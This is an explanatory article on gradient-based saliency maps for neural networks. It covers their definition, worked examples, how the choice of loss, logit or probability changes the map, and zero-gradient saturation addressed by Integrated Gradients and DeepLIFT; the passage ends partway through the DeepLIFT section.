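# Gradient-based saliency maps: definition, zero-gradient regions, and change during training

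## What a gradient-based saliency map is

A gradient-based saliency map is an array of numbers, usually displayed as an image, that shows how sensitive a neural network is to each feature of one input. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence converted to numbers, or a row of measurements. For each feature, the map holds a partial derivative, which is the rate at which a quantity the network computes, such as its error on that input, changes when that feature alone changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents an early version for image classifiers, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

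The map depends on the network's weights as well as on the input. Training changes the weights, so the map of a fixed input also changes.

### Networks, losses and training

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of an input $x$ and a large set of adjustable numbers $\theta$, the weights. Its units are arranged in layers, and each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=\max(0,a)$.

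A classifier outputs one score per class, called the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1: $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $L=-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the true class. The loss is about 0.69 when $p_t = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p_t = 0.99$.

Training lowers the average loss by changing the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 give an epoch of 20 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps, and a plateau is a stretch where the curve is nearly flat. A plateau does not prove that training is over, because the loss can stay almost constant for many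 steps and then fall again, which Google describes as a false sense of convergence.

### The definition

In its basic form the map is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed:

$$g(x)=\frac{\partial L(f(x;\theta))}{\partial x}$$

The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per input feature, so it has the same shape as the input. *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering* (2021) defines the saliency map as the absolute value of this gradient.

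Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit of one class instead. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, where the score is $S_c(I)=w_c^{T}I+b_c$ and the size of each weight shows directly how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear. Near a given image $I_0$, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its score by a linear function, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives

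$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A large entry in $w$ therefore marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot.

Sources use the term for gradients of different quantities. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines saliency using the score of the predicted class, while *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) differentiates the class probability. Another textbook chapter, *Saliency Maps*, refers to the loss in its text but differentiates the class score in its formula. The gradients of the loss, logit and probability can differ in size and pattern, so it helps to check which one a figure shows.

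### Input gradients and weight gradients

Training relies on gradients as well, but with respect to the weights. Both kinds come out of the same procedure, backpropagation, which starts at the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. Suppose the first layer computes $a=Wx+b$, and the backward pass has just arrived there with $\delta=\partial L/\partial a$. Two more products are then available:

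$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\delta x^{T},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=W^{T}\delta$$

Training updates the weights $W$ using the gradient with respect to $W$, usually averaged over a batch. A saliency map is the gradient with respect to a single input. Training does not require this gradient, and computing it does not change the network.

A feature's input gradient can be 0 when its weight gradient is not, and vice versa. If a pixel has the value 0, the gradient for its first-layer weights is 0 on that image, because $x$ multiplies $\delta$, but its input gradient may be large. A feature whose first-layer weights are all 0 has an input gradient of 0, even if training is about to make those weights nonzero.

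### A worked example

A forward pass first runs the input through the network and stores each unit's output. The user then chooses which quantity to differentiate, and a backward pass computes its derivative with respect to the input. Finally, the user chooses how to display the result.

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units, two classes A and B, and no biases:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2),\quad z_A=2h_1,\quad z_B=h_2$$

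Let the input be $(2, 3)$ and the true class A. Both weighted sums equal 1 in the forward pass, so both units are on, and the logits are $z_A=2$ and $z_B=1$. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and the loss is 0.313.

The class A logit increases by 2 per unit of $h_1$, and $h_1$ changes by 2 per unit of $x_1$ and by $-1$ per unit of $x_2$. The gradient of the logit with respect to the input is therefore $(4,-2)$.

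The loss gradient needs both logits. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the label, here $-0.269$ for A and $0.269$ for B. Carried back through the output weights, these become $-0.538$ at the first unit and $0.269$ at the second. Both units are on, so the ReLUs let the values through unchanged. At the input the contributions from the two units add up:

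- for $x_1$: $2\times(-0.538)+(-1)\times 0.269=-1.345$
- for $x_2$: $(-1)\times(-0.538)+1\times 0.269=0.807$

We can check the gradient by changing the input slightly. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 moves the logits to 2.04 and 0.99, and the loss falls from 0.3133 to 0.3001. This change of $-0.0132$ is close to the $-0.0134$ predicted from the gradient. The difference comes from the curvature of the loss, and it shrinks faster than the change in input does. The logit of class A rises by exactly the predicted 0.04, because a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off.

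Whether a ReLU unit is on or off also affects the backward pass. At the input $(3, 2)$, the second unit's weighted sum is $-1$, so its output is 0. The ReLU rule that Simonyan and colleagues give multiplies the gradient arriving at such a unit by zero, so the unit adds nothing to the map. Even an important input feature can lose its whole gradient this way.

### From derivatives to a picture

The raw map is signed. In the example, $-1.345$ for $x_1$ means that raising $x_1$ lowers the loss. Many authors display only the absolute value. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that whether this helps depends on the data. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign is worth keeping because a positive gradient is evidence for the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures. The paper suggests that this is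 because the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones.

Colour images have three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three, so a pixel with derivatives 0.2, $-0.7$ and 0.1 gets 0.7. Adding the three derivatives would give $-0.4$, because the positive ones would cancel part of the negative one.

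A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, so the map may look almost entirely black unless the values are adjusted before display. Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile. Authors also commonly rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, and *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* also applies a threshold, which produces a black-and-white mask.

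Rescaling discards the magnitude of a map's values. If further training multiplied both output weights in the example by 5, the logits would become 10 and 5, the loss would drop to 0.007, and the loss gradient would shrink to $(-0.167, 0.100)$, about an eighth of what it was. But dividing each absolute map by its largest entry gives $(1, 0.6)$ both before and after the change, so the two pictures look identical. Rescaling can also make a map of tiny, meaningless values look as vivid as one with large values.

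Removing gradient size is appropriate when comparing patterns between checkpoints, provided that the size is reported separately, but it can be a fault for other purposes. *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation* (2019) instead sums the absolute loss gradients over the whole image, which gives a single number that reflects their size but not their pattern.

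### Averaging over many inputs

A saliency map describes one input. To rank features across a whole dataset, researchers average the maps. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, did this in knot theory. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an integer from the algebraic side of the subject, out of a list of geometric measurements. It had three hidden layers of 300 units and reached 78% accuracy on knots held out from training, against a baseline of 25%. For each measurement $i$ they then computed

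$$r_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the dataset. The sentence introducing the formula speaks only of averaging the gradient, but the formula takes the absolute value first, and the order matters. A feature with gradient $+1$ on half the knots and $-1$ on the other half scores 1 under this formula. If the signs stayed in, it would score 0 and look irrelevant. The average has its own blind spot: a feature with gradient 0.1 everywhere gets the same score as one with gradient 10 on a single knot in a hundred.

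Such a ranking also depends on units. Measuring a length in metres instead of centimetres makes its gradient a hundred times larger, though the knot is unchanged. Davies and colleagues normalised every feature beforehand (they report subtracting the mean and dividing by the variance), so the scores compare changes on the normalised scale.

Three inputs had the highest scores, all describing the cusp shape: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, and the longitudinal translation. The team retrained the network ten times, with new random seeds and new splits of the data, to put confidence intervals on the scores. They also trained a new network on those three inputs alone, and it performed as well as the original. The second test is more convincing because it doesn't use gradients to measure importance. It shows that the three inputs are enough to predict the signature this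 well, but not that the first network ignored the other inputs, which may carry overlapping information.

In a second study in the same paper, on graphs from representation theory, Davies and colleagues kept the nodes whose absolute loss gradient exceeded the 99th percentile. They caution that pictures made from single snapshots of a trained model will vary over time and between random seeds, and they base their finding on statistics from many runs.

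### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient-based saliency map measures local sensitivity, meaning how the output responds to a small change from the current input. This differs from contribution, which is how much of the present output a feature accounts for. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector, where sensitivity concerns what would make an image more or less a car and contribution concerns what makes it a car in the first place.

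The two can differ widely, as the small network above shows. Its logit gradient at $(2, 3)$ is $(4,-2)$, so $x_1$ appears twice as important as $x_2$. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 8 and $-6$, which sum to the logit, 2, as they must in any ReLU network without biases. By this measure, the inputs make large, opposing contributions that mostly cancel, which the gradient alone doesn't show.

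The gradient is also local, so it can be wrong about larger changes to the input. If $x_2$ rises from 3 to 5, the gradient predicts that the logit will fall by 4, to $-2$. The logit actually stops at 0, because the first unit switches off on the way.

Unlike a gradient, a feature's contribution must be measured from a reference input, called a baseline. Multiplying the gradient by the input value implicitly uses zero as the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the resulting map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier identifies the ball correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every way of dividing a prediction among features depends on such assumptions. Many of the methods they survey satisfy completeness, which requires the shares to add up to the output at the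 input minus the output at the baseline. In the example, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$ changes the shares from 8 and $-6$ to 0 and $-2$, while the gradient at $(2, 3)$ is still $(4,-2)$.

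## How the choice of loss, logit or probability changes the map

Loss, logit and probability maps are all built from the gradients of the class logits with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x z_k$ for class $k$. A logit map shows one of these gradients. The loss and the probabilities are computed after the softmax, so their maps combine the gradients of all the classes, with weights that depend on the network's confidence.

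### The loss gradient

For an input whose true class is $t$, the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits is

$$L=-\log p_t=-z_t+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which equals $p_k$. The first term adds $-1$ if $k$ is the true class. Writing the label as $y_k$ (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), we get $\partial L/\partial z_k=p_k-y_k$. This difference is the output error for class $k$. The chain rule then gives the loss gradient, which Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive in the same way:

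$$\nabla_x L=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

The output errors always add up to 0, because the probabilities and the labels each add up to 1. If the true class has probability 0.7 and its two rivals have 0.2 and 0.1, the errors are $-0.3$, $0.2$ and $0.1$. This lets us regroup the sum into differences between the true class and each rival:

$$\nabla_x L=-\sum_{k\neq t}p_k\,(\nabla_x z_t-\nabla_x z_k)$$

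A pixel that raises every logit by the same amount therefore has a loss gradient of 0. As $p_t$ approaches 1, every weight $p_k$ in the sum approaches 0, so the map fades over the whole input. By contrast, a flat region inside the network can remove the gradient of some features and leave others.

The fading depends on the logit gradients staying bounded. *GAUGE* (2026) includes this condition when it makes the same argument for a classifier with several types of input. Training can break this condition. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a network ranks the true class first on every training example, multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss. The same multiplication enlarges the logit gradients. In the two-unit network from the previous section, multiplying the output weights by 5 shrank the loss gradient at $(2,3)$, but it also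 increased the gradient of the class A logit from $(4,-2)$ to $(20,-10)$.

For an example near the decision boundary, even the loss gradient can grow. If the true class leads by only 0.1, the same multiplication lowers the loss from 0.644 to 0.474 but makes the loss gradient almost four times larger, because the output error falls only from 0.475 to 0.378. At large margins, the loss gradient shrinks because the output error falls exponentially, which outweighs the multiplication.

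### The probability gradient

The derivative of one softmax output with respect to one logit is $p_c(1-p_c)$ if they belong to the same class and $-p_c p_k$ if they don't. Summing over the logits gives

$$\nabla_x p_c=p_c\Big(\nabla_x z_c-\sum_k p_k\nabla_x z_k\Big)$$

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand use this formula in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* to explain why they differentiate logits. The probability gradient vanishes at both extremes of $p_c$, again assuming that the logit gradients stay bounded. As $p_c$ approaches 0, the factor in front of the brackets shrinks the gradient toward 0. As $p_c$ approaches 1, the sum in the brackets approaches $\nabla_x z_c$ and cancels the first term.

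The loss is $L=-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability of the true class, so $\nabla_x p_t=-p_t\nabla_x L$. At any one input, the loss map and the true-class probability map therefore differ only in sign and overall scale. Taking absolute values and dividing each map by its largest entry makes them identical, for any number of classes.

Lerma and Lucas use this to argue for taking the gradient of one probability, which contains the feature's whole effect on the loss. The gradient of one logit omits part of that effect because the loss also depends on the other logits.

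### Two classes at different levels of confidence

The two-unit network can show the effect of confidence by itself. At $(2,3)$ the logit gradients are $(4,-2)$ for class A and $(-1,1)$ for class B, so the gradient of the difference $z_A-z_B$ is $(5,-3)$. Adding a constant to the class A logit changes the probabilities without changing any of these gradients. With two classes and A as the true class, the formulas reduce to

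$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_A)\,\nabla_x(z_A-z_B),\qquad \nabla_x p_A=p_A(1-p_A)\,\nabla_x(z_A-z_B)$$

| Probability of the true class A | Loss factor $1-p_A$ | Loss gradient | Probability factor $p_A(1-p_A)$ | Probability gradient | Logit A gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | (−2, 1.2) | 0.24 | (1.2, −0.72) | (4, −2) |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | (−0.005, 0.003) | 0.001 | (0.005, −0.003) | (4, −2) |
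| 0.001 | 0.999 | (−4.995, 2.997) | 0.001 | (0.005, −0.003) | (4, −2) |

As $p_A$ rises from 0.6 to 0.999, the loss gradient becomes 400 times smaller and the probability gradient 240 times smaller. In the last row, where the network is confident and wrong, the loss gradient is close to its largest possible size, but the probability gradient is as small as it was for the confident correct answer. A probability map can therefore be faint even when the network is making a serious mistake. A loss map can be faint in that case only if the logit gradients are themselves small or nearly equal across the classes.

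The normalised loss and probability maps are $(1, 0.6)$ in every row. The logit map is $(1, 0.5)$ because it leaves out class B, so a single logit can give a different pattern even with two classes.

### Why three classes can change the pattern

With more than two classes, confidence can change the pattern of the loss map as well as its size. Suppose the first input feature separates class A from B and the second separates A from C, with logit gradients $(2,2)$ for A, $(-2,2)$ for B and $(2,-2)$ for C. If A is the true class, the loss gradient is $(-4p_B,-4p_C)$.

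At probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, B is the main rival, and the loss gradient is $(-1.2,-0.4)$, which normalises to $(1, 0.33)$. If constants added to the logits change the probabilities to 0.999, 0.0001 and 0.0009, the third class becomes the main rival. The gradient is then $(-0.0004,-0.0036)$, which normalises to $(0.11, 1)$. The ranking of the two features has reversed, although the logit gradients are unchanged. Normalising a loss map removes the effect of overall confidence, but not the effect of which rival is most probable. Comparisons of normalised loss maps from two checkpoints have to allow for this.

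The probabilities of different classes also give different maps here. When the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient of $p_A$ is $(0.72, 0.24)$ and that of $p_B$ is $(-0.84, 0.12)$. With only two classes, the two gradients would be exact opposites.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent result for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer of an image network to make a coarse heatmap. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. According to the paper, this helps because one class's logit heatmap may also highlight regions that belong to another class, and the subtraction removes them.

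In the large language model OLMoE-1B-7B, the choice changed which prompt tokens (the words and word pieces that the model takes as input) ranked highest. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) compared rankings based on the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated token, using 120 questions. The Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The overlap among the top five tokens was between 0.43 and 0.60.

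The gradients of a probability and its logarithm have the same pattern at any one input, but the maps behind the last correlation can still differ because Nguyen used Integrated Gradients. This method averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The probability changes along that line, so the two averages weight the points on it differently. An image example from Lerma and Lucas is consistent with this explanation. Switching from probability to log-probability barely changed the Grad-CAM heatmap but visibly changed the heatmap from a path-based version of Grad-CAM. Numerical error may also account for some of the disagreement in Nguyen's figures. In a separate test on 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores differed from the change it should have equalled by a median of 47% to 121%, depending on the number of steps along the line.

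### Tiny gradients and exact zeros

In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so confidence alone makes the cross-entropy gradient tiny but not zero. Rescaling can still recover the gradient's pattern, which would be impossible if the gradient were exactly zero.

Hinge loss produces exact zeros by design. In its common multi-class form it is

$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\max\big(0,\;1-(z_t-\max_{k\neq t}z_k)\big)$$

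The quantity in the inner brackets is the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Once the margin exceeds 1, the loss is 0 and stays 0 under small changes to the input, so the entire map is blank. In the two-class example, $p_A=0.6$ corresponds to a margin of 0.405, and the hinge gradient is $(-5,3)$. At $p_A=0.999$ the margin is 6.907 and the hinge gradient is $(0,0)$, even though the logits depend on the features just as much as before. Cross-entropy still gives $(-0.005,0.003)$ at that point.

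Rounding can also produce zeros. Numbers in the common 32-bit format have 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between 1 and the next number below it is $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006. With two classes, $p_t$ rounds to 1 at a margin of about 17 (between 16.6 and 17.3, depending on the order of the operations), and the true-class output error becomes exactly 0. The rival's probability is close to 0, where the format's numbers are much closer together, so it doesn't round to 0 until the margin reaches about 104, or about 87 on hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with 0.

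Between those two margins, the computed map is nonzero but wrong. At a margin of 20 in the two-class example, the correct loss gradient is $p_B\times(-5,3)$. A program that subtracts the label from the rounded probability loses the class A term and returns $p_B\times(-1,1)$. After normalisation, the map is $(1,1)$ instead of $(1,0.6)$. A very faint loss map, once rescaled, may therefore show the gradient of the rival class's logit instead of the loss gradient.

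Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found such zeros in the loss gradients of a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They were testing attacks that follow the loss gradient to find a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change the predicted classes, and counted the zero entries in the gradients for the correctly classified images among 1,000 test points. With the original logits, almost every entry was 0 and the attack was ineffective, so the network appeared more robust than it was. Dividing the logits restored usable gradients and made the attack far more successful. A loss map for the original network would have been almost blank, even though changing the pixels could change its predictions.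 Division is only a partial remedy for a saliency map, because with more than two classes it also makes the weights of the rival classes more equal.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Logit gradients avoid the problem of confidence, but they have a weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, trace to the softmax. Take any function $q(x)$ of the input and add it to all the logits:

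$$\tilde z_k(x)=z_k(x)+q(x)$$

Adding the same function $q(x)$ to every logit $z_k$ multiplies each exponential in the softmax by $e^{q(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities, the loss and their gradients therefore stay the same at every input. However, each logit gradient becomes $\nabla_x z_k+\nabla_x q$, where $q$ can be any differentiable function.

In the two-unit network, adding $q(x)=-4x_1+2x_2$ to every logit changes the class A logit gradient at $(2,3)$ from $(4,-2)$ to $(0,0)$, so its map goes blank. Adding $q(x)=10x_2$ instead changes the gradient to $(4,8)$, which makes $x_2$ seem to matter most. In both cases, the probability of A remains 0.731 and the loss gradient remains $(-1.345,0.807)$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, show on a trained image network that such a change can redirect logit-based heatmaps without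 changing probability-based ones.

Training does not determine the part of the logits shared by all classes, because the loss does not depend on it. The final layer computes each logit as $w_k\cdot h+b_k$, where $h$ is the output of the last hidden layer. The loss gradient for $w_k$ is $(p_k-y_k)h$, and these gradients add up to 0 over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the $w_k$. The average logit therefore still weights the learned features by the average of the randomly initialised $w_k$, and its gradient is part of every class's logit map. Penalties on large weights, or optimisers that scale each weight's step separately, can change the sum, but this change does not itself improve the predictions. Lerma and Lucas conclude that two training runs could end with the same probabilities near an input and very different logit maps, but they do not measure how often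 this happens.

### Why ordinary logit maps still look meaningful

The logit gradients of ordinary networks often pick out the object, which is surprising if logit gradients can be arbitrary. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret read a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, so that $p(x\mid \text{class } k)$ is proportional to $e^{z_k(x)}$ when classes are equally common. Under this reading, the logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class. The function $q$ changes which images count as typical without changing how the network classifies them. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logit maps look structured when this implied density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

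They tested the idea by training four 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training and reached 78.01% accuracy. The second had a penalty called score matching, which pulled the implied density towards the data, and reached 72.20%. The third had a penalty with the opposite effect and reached 74.87%. The fourth had a penalty on large logit gradients and reached 76.60%.

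To check the densities, the researchers generated images by gradient ascent on the logit from random inputs, then classified them with a separately trained network. It assigned the intended class to 59.47% of the images from the ordinary network, 72.75% with score matching, 16.40% with the opposite penalty and 80.07% with the penalty on gradient size. To check the maps, they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. If a map is good, replacing these pixels should have little effect on accuracy. The networks with score matching or the gradient-size penalty kept the most accuracy, and the one with the opposite penalty kept the least.

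Part of that result could be because some of the networks tolerate missing pixels better. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to remove, but tested only the ordinary network on the resulting images. Maps from the networks trained with score matching and with the gradient-size penalty identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own map did. This is good evidence that a logit map's apparent quality can come from something other than the network it is supposed to explain, such as the structure of the images.

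The evidence for density as the cause is weaker. The penalty on gradient size, which does not involve density, produced the best generated images, so smoother gradients could explain much of the improvement. The experiment also did not add a function $q$ to the logits or compare logit maps with loss maps. The shift argument is algebraic and needs no experiment, but we still don't know how large the shared part is in ordinary networks.

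The shift doesn't affect loss or probability gradients, but other changes can. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple to the loss. A ripple of $0.001\sin(1000x_1)$, for example, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 1. For a confidently classified image, whose own loss gradient is near zero, the ripple would dominate the map. Unlike the shift, the ripple changes the loss itself, if only slightly, and the gradient is correct for the changed loss.

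### Which quantity suits which question

Researchers' choices differ with their aims. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) says logit gradients are more common in explanation research, but uses the negative log-probability to match the theory of training it builds on. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the gradient of a class's log-probability, which for the true class is the loss gradient with its sign reversed. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, where vanishing gradients are a problem. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against logit gradients altogether.

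The loss gradient shows which small changes to the input would make the network's answer better or worse. Its size depends on both the output error and the sensitivity of the logits, so a fall in the total absolute loss gradient, the measure used in *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation*, does not by itself mean that the network relies less on the image. The probability gradient is useful to someone who acts on the reported probability and wants to know what would change it. Both maps are faint when the network is confident and correct, because a small change to the input then has little effect on the loss or the probability.

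The gradient of the logit difference $z_c-z_k$ shows what favours one class over another, regardless of confidence, better than the gradient of either logit, because the shared function $q$ cancels and no factor of $1-p$ shrinks the result. Nguyen cites Yin and Neubig (2022), who found that explaining why a language model chose one word over a specific alternative gave more interpretable attributions than explaining the chosen word alone.

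The log-odds extend this to all the rivals together:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=z_t-\log\sum_{k\neq t}e^{z_k},\qquad \nabla_x\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=-\frac{\nabla_x L}{1-p_t}$$

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same relation for gradients with respect to a language model's weights, and notes that cross-entropy adds exactly the factor $1-p_t$. In the two-class example, the log-odds gradient is $(5,-3)$ at every level of confidence. In the three-class example, it is $(3,1)$ at $p_A=0.6$ and $(0.4,3.6)$ at $p_A=0.999$, so it does not shrink, but its direction still changes as the main rival changes. A program should compute the log-odds gradient from the logits, since $1-p_t$ may have rounded to 0.

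The gradient of a single logit is still useful for a confident prediction when the aim is to see what affects that score in a given network. For comparisons between checkpoints or training runs, subtracting the average logit gradient across all classes removes the part that has no effect on the predictions.

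## Inputs where the gradient is zero although a feature matters

Differentiating the log-odds stops confidence from shrinking the whole map, but the gradient can still vanish inside the network if the learned function is flat in the direction of a feature. Moving the feature to its present value may have raised the output a lot, but if another small change to it has no effect, its gradient is 0.

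### How flat regions form

A ReLU unit that is off passes no gradient back, so a feature that affects the output only through that unit has a gradient of 0. In a large network, a feature usually feeds many units, so its gradient is exactly 0 only if every path from it to the output passes through a unit that is off, or if the gradients along the remaining paths cancel.

A capped output has zero gradient above its cap. For example, $\min(a,1)$ rises with $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. A network can learn this cap with an ordinary ReLU, because $\min(a,1) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$.

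Smooth activations flatten gradually. The sigmoid $s(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its derivative, $s(a)(1-s(a))$, is 0.25 at $a=0$ and 0.000045 at $a=10$. The derivative never reaches 0 in exact arithmetic, but a value this small looks the same as 0 on a saliency map. A feature is saturated when it has already had its full effect on the output, whether the curve beyond that point is exactly or nearly flat.

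### Two functions that stop rising

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

Let the input be $x=2$ and the baseline 0. At the baseline the unit outputs 1, so $f(0)=0$. At $x=2$ the weighted sum is $-1$, so the unit outputs 0 and $f(2)=1$. Since $x$ is the only input, it accounts for the whole increase of 1. But the gradient at $x=2$ is 0, because $f(x)=x$ only up to $x=1$ and $f$ is constant after that.

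A smooth function can have a gradient close to zero even though the feature matters. For example, $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, while its derivative, $5e^{-5x}$, falls from 5 to 0.034. The gradient at $x=1$ is therefore about a thirtieth of the average slope over that interval.

A small gradient of this kind can change the ranking of features. Suppose the output is $1-e^{-5x_1}+0.05x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$. The gradients with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.034 and 0.05, so $x_2$ ranks higher on the saliency map. But when the input changes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $x_1$ adds 0.993 to the output and $x_2$ adds 0.05.

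### The sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the first example into an axiom they call sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network gives them different outputs, an attribution method must give that feature a nonzero score. The gradient violates this axiom because, in that example, it gives $x$ a score of 0 even though the output changes from 0 to 1.

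A companion axiom requires a feature to score 0 if the function does not depend on it at all. The gradient does satisfy this axiom, so a nonzero gradient proves that the output depends on the feature. A zero gradient does not show whether the output depends on the feature beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

Sensitivity is a weak condition because it applies only when a single feature differs, and a method could satisfy it by giving that feature a score of 0.0001. Completeness is stronger because it fixes the total of the scores, so if only one feature differs, that feature must receive the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they found no experiment that could separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or from the side effects of altering the data.

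Removing one feature at a time and recording the change in output can also miss important features when a function is saturated. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the two-input function $y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-i_1-i_2)$ at the point $(1,1)$, where both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there, so this method would also score both inputs at 0. The output falls only when both inputs are set to 0.

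### Gradient times input

The simplest modification is the product already used for the two-unit network:

$$\text{score}_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For the worked function, multiplying the input by the gradient gives $2\times 0=0$. Shrikumar and colleagues often prefer this product to the gradient alone because it accounts for the input's sign and strength. However, it cannot recover a feature's effect when the derivative is 0.

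The score can also be too large. For example, a ReLU unit with a bias of $-10$ has an output and a score of 0 when $x$ is just below 10. Just above 10, the output is barely positive, but the score jumps to slightly more than 10.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a line, to satisfy the sensitivity axiom. With $x'$ as the baseline, the formula is

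$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the worked example, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is $\tfrac12$. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1. The method recovers the effect because the line passes through the region where the output is still rising. It satisfies completeness because integrating the gradient along the line gives the total change in the output.

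In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points. With $m=1$, the only point is the input itself, and with a baseline of 0 the formula reduces to gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output.

The smooth function shows why the check is worthwhile. Its score should be 0.993, but their formula gives 0.874 with 20 steps and 0.944 with 50, because it uses the gradient at the end of each step, where the curve is flatter than at the start.

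### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, works with differences instead of derivatives. It runs both the input and the baseline through the network and records how much each unit's value changes between them, written $\Delta$. For a nonlinear unit with input $u$ and output $h$, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two changes, called a multiplier:

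$$m_{u\to h}=\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta u}$$

For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. The method combines multipliers by the chain rule, as backpropagation does with derivatives. The score of feature $i$ is its multiplier times $\Delta x_i$.

In the worked network, let $u=1-x$ and $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, so that $f=1-h$. Moving from the baseline to the input changes $x$ by 2, $u$ by $-2$ and $h$ by $-1$. The three multipliers are:

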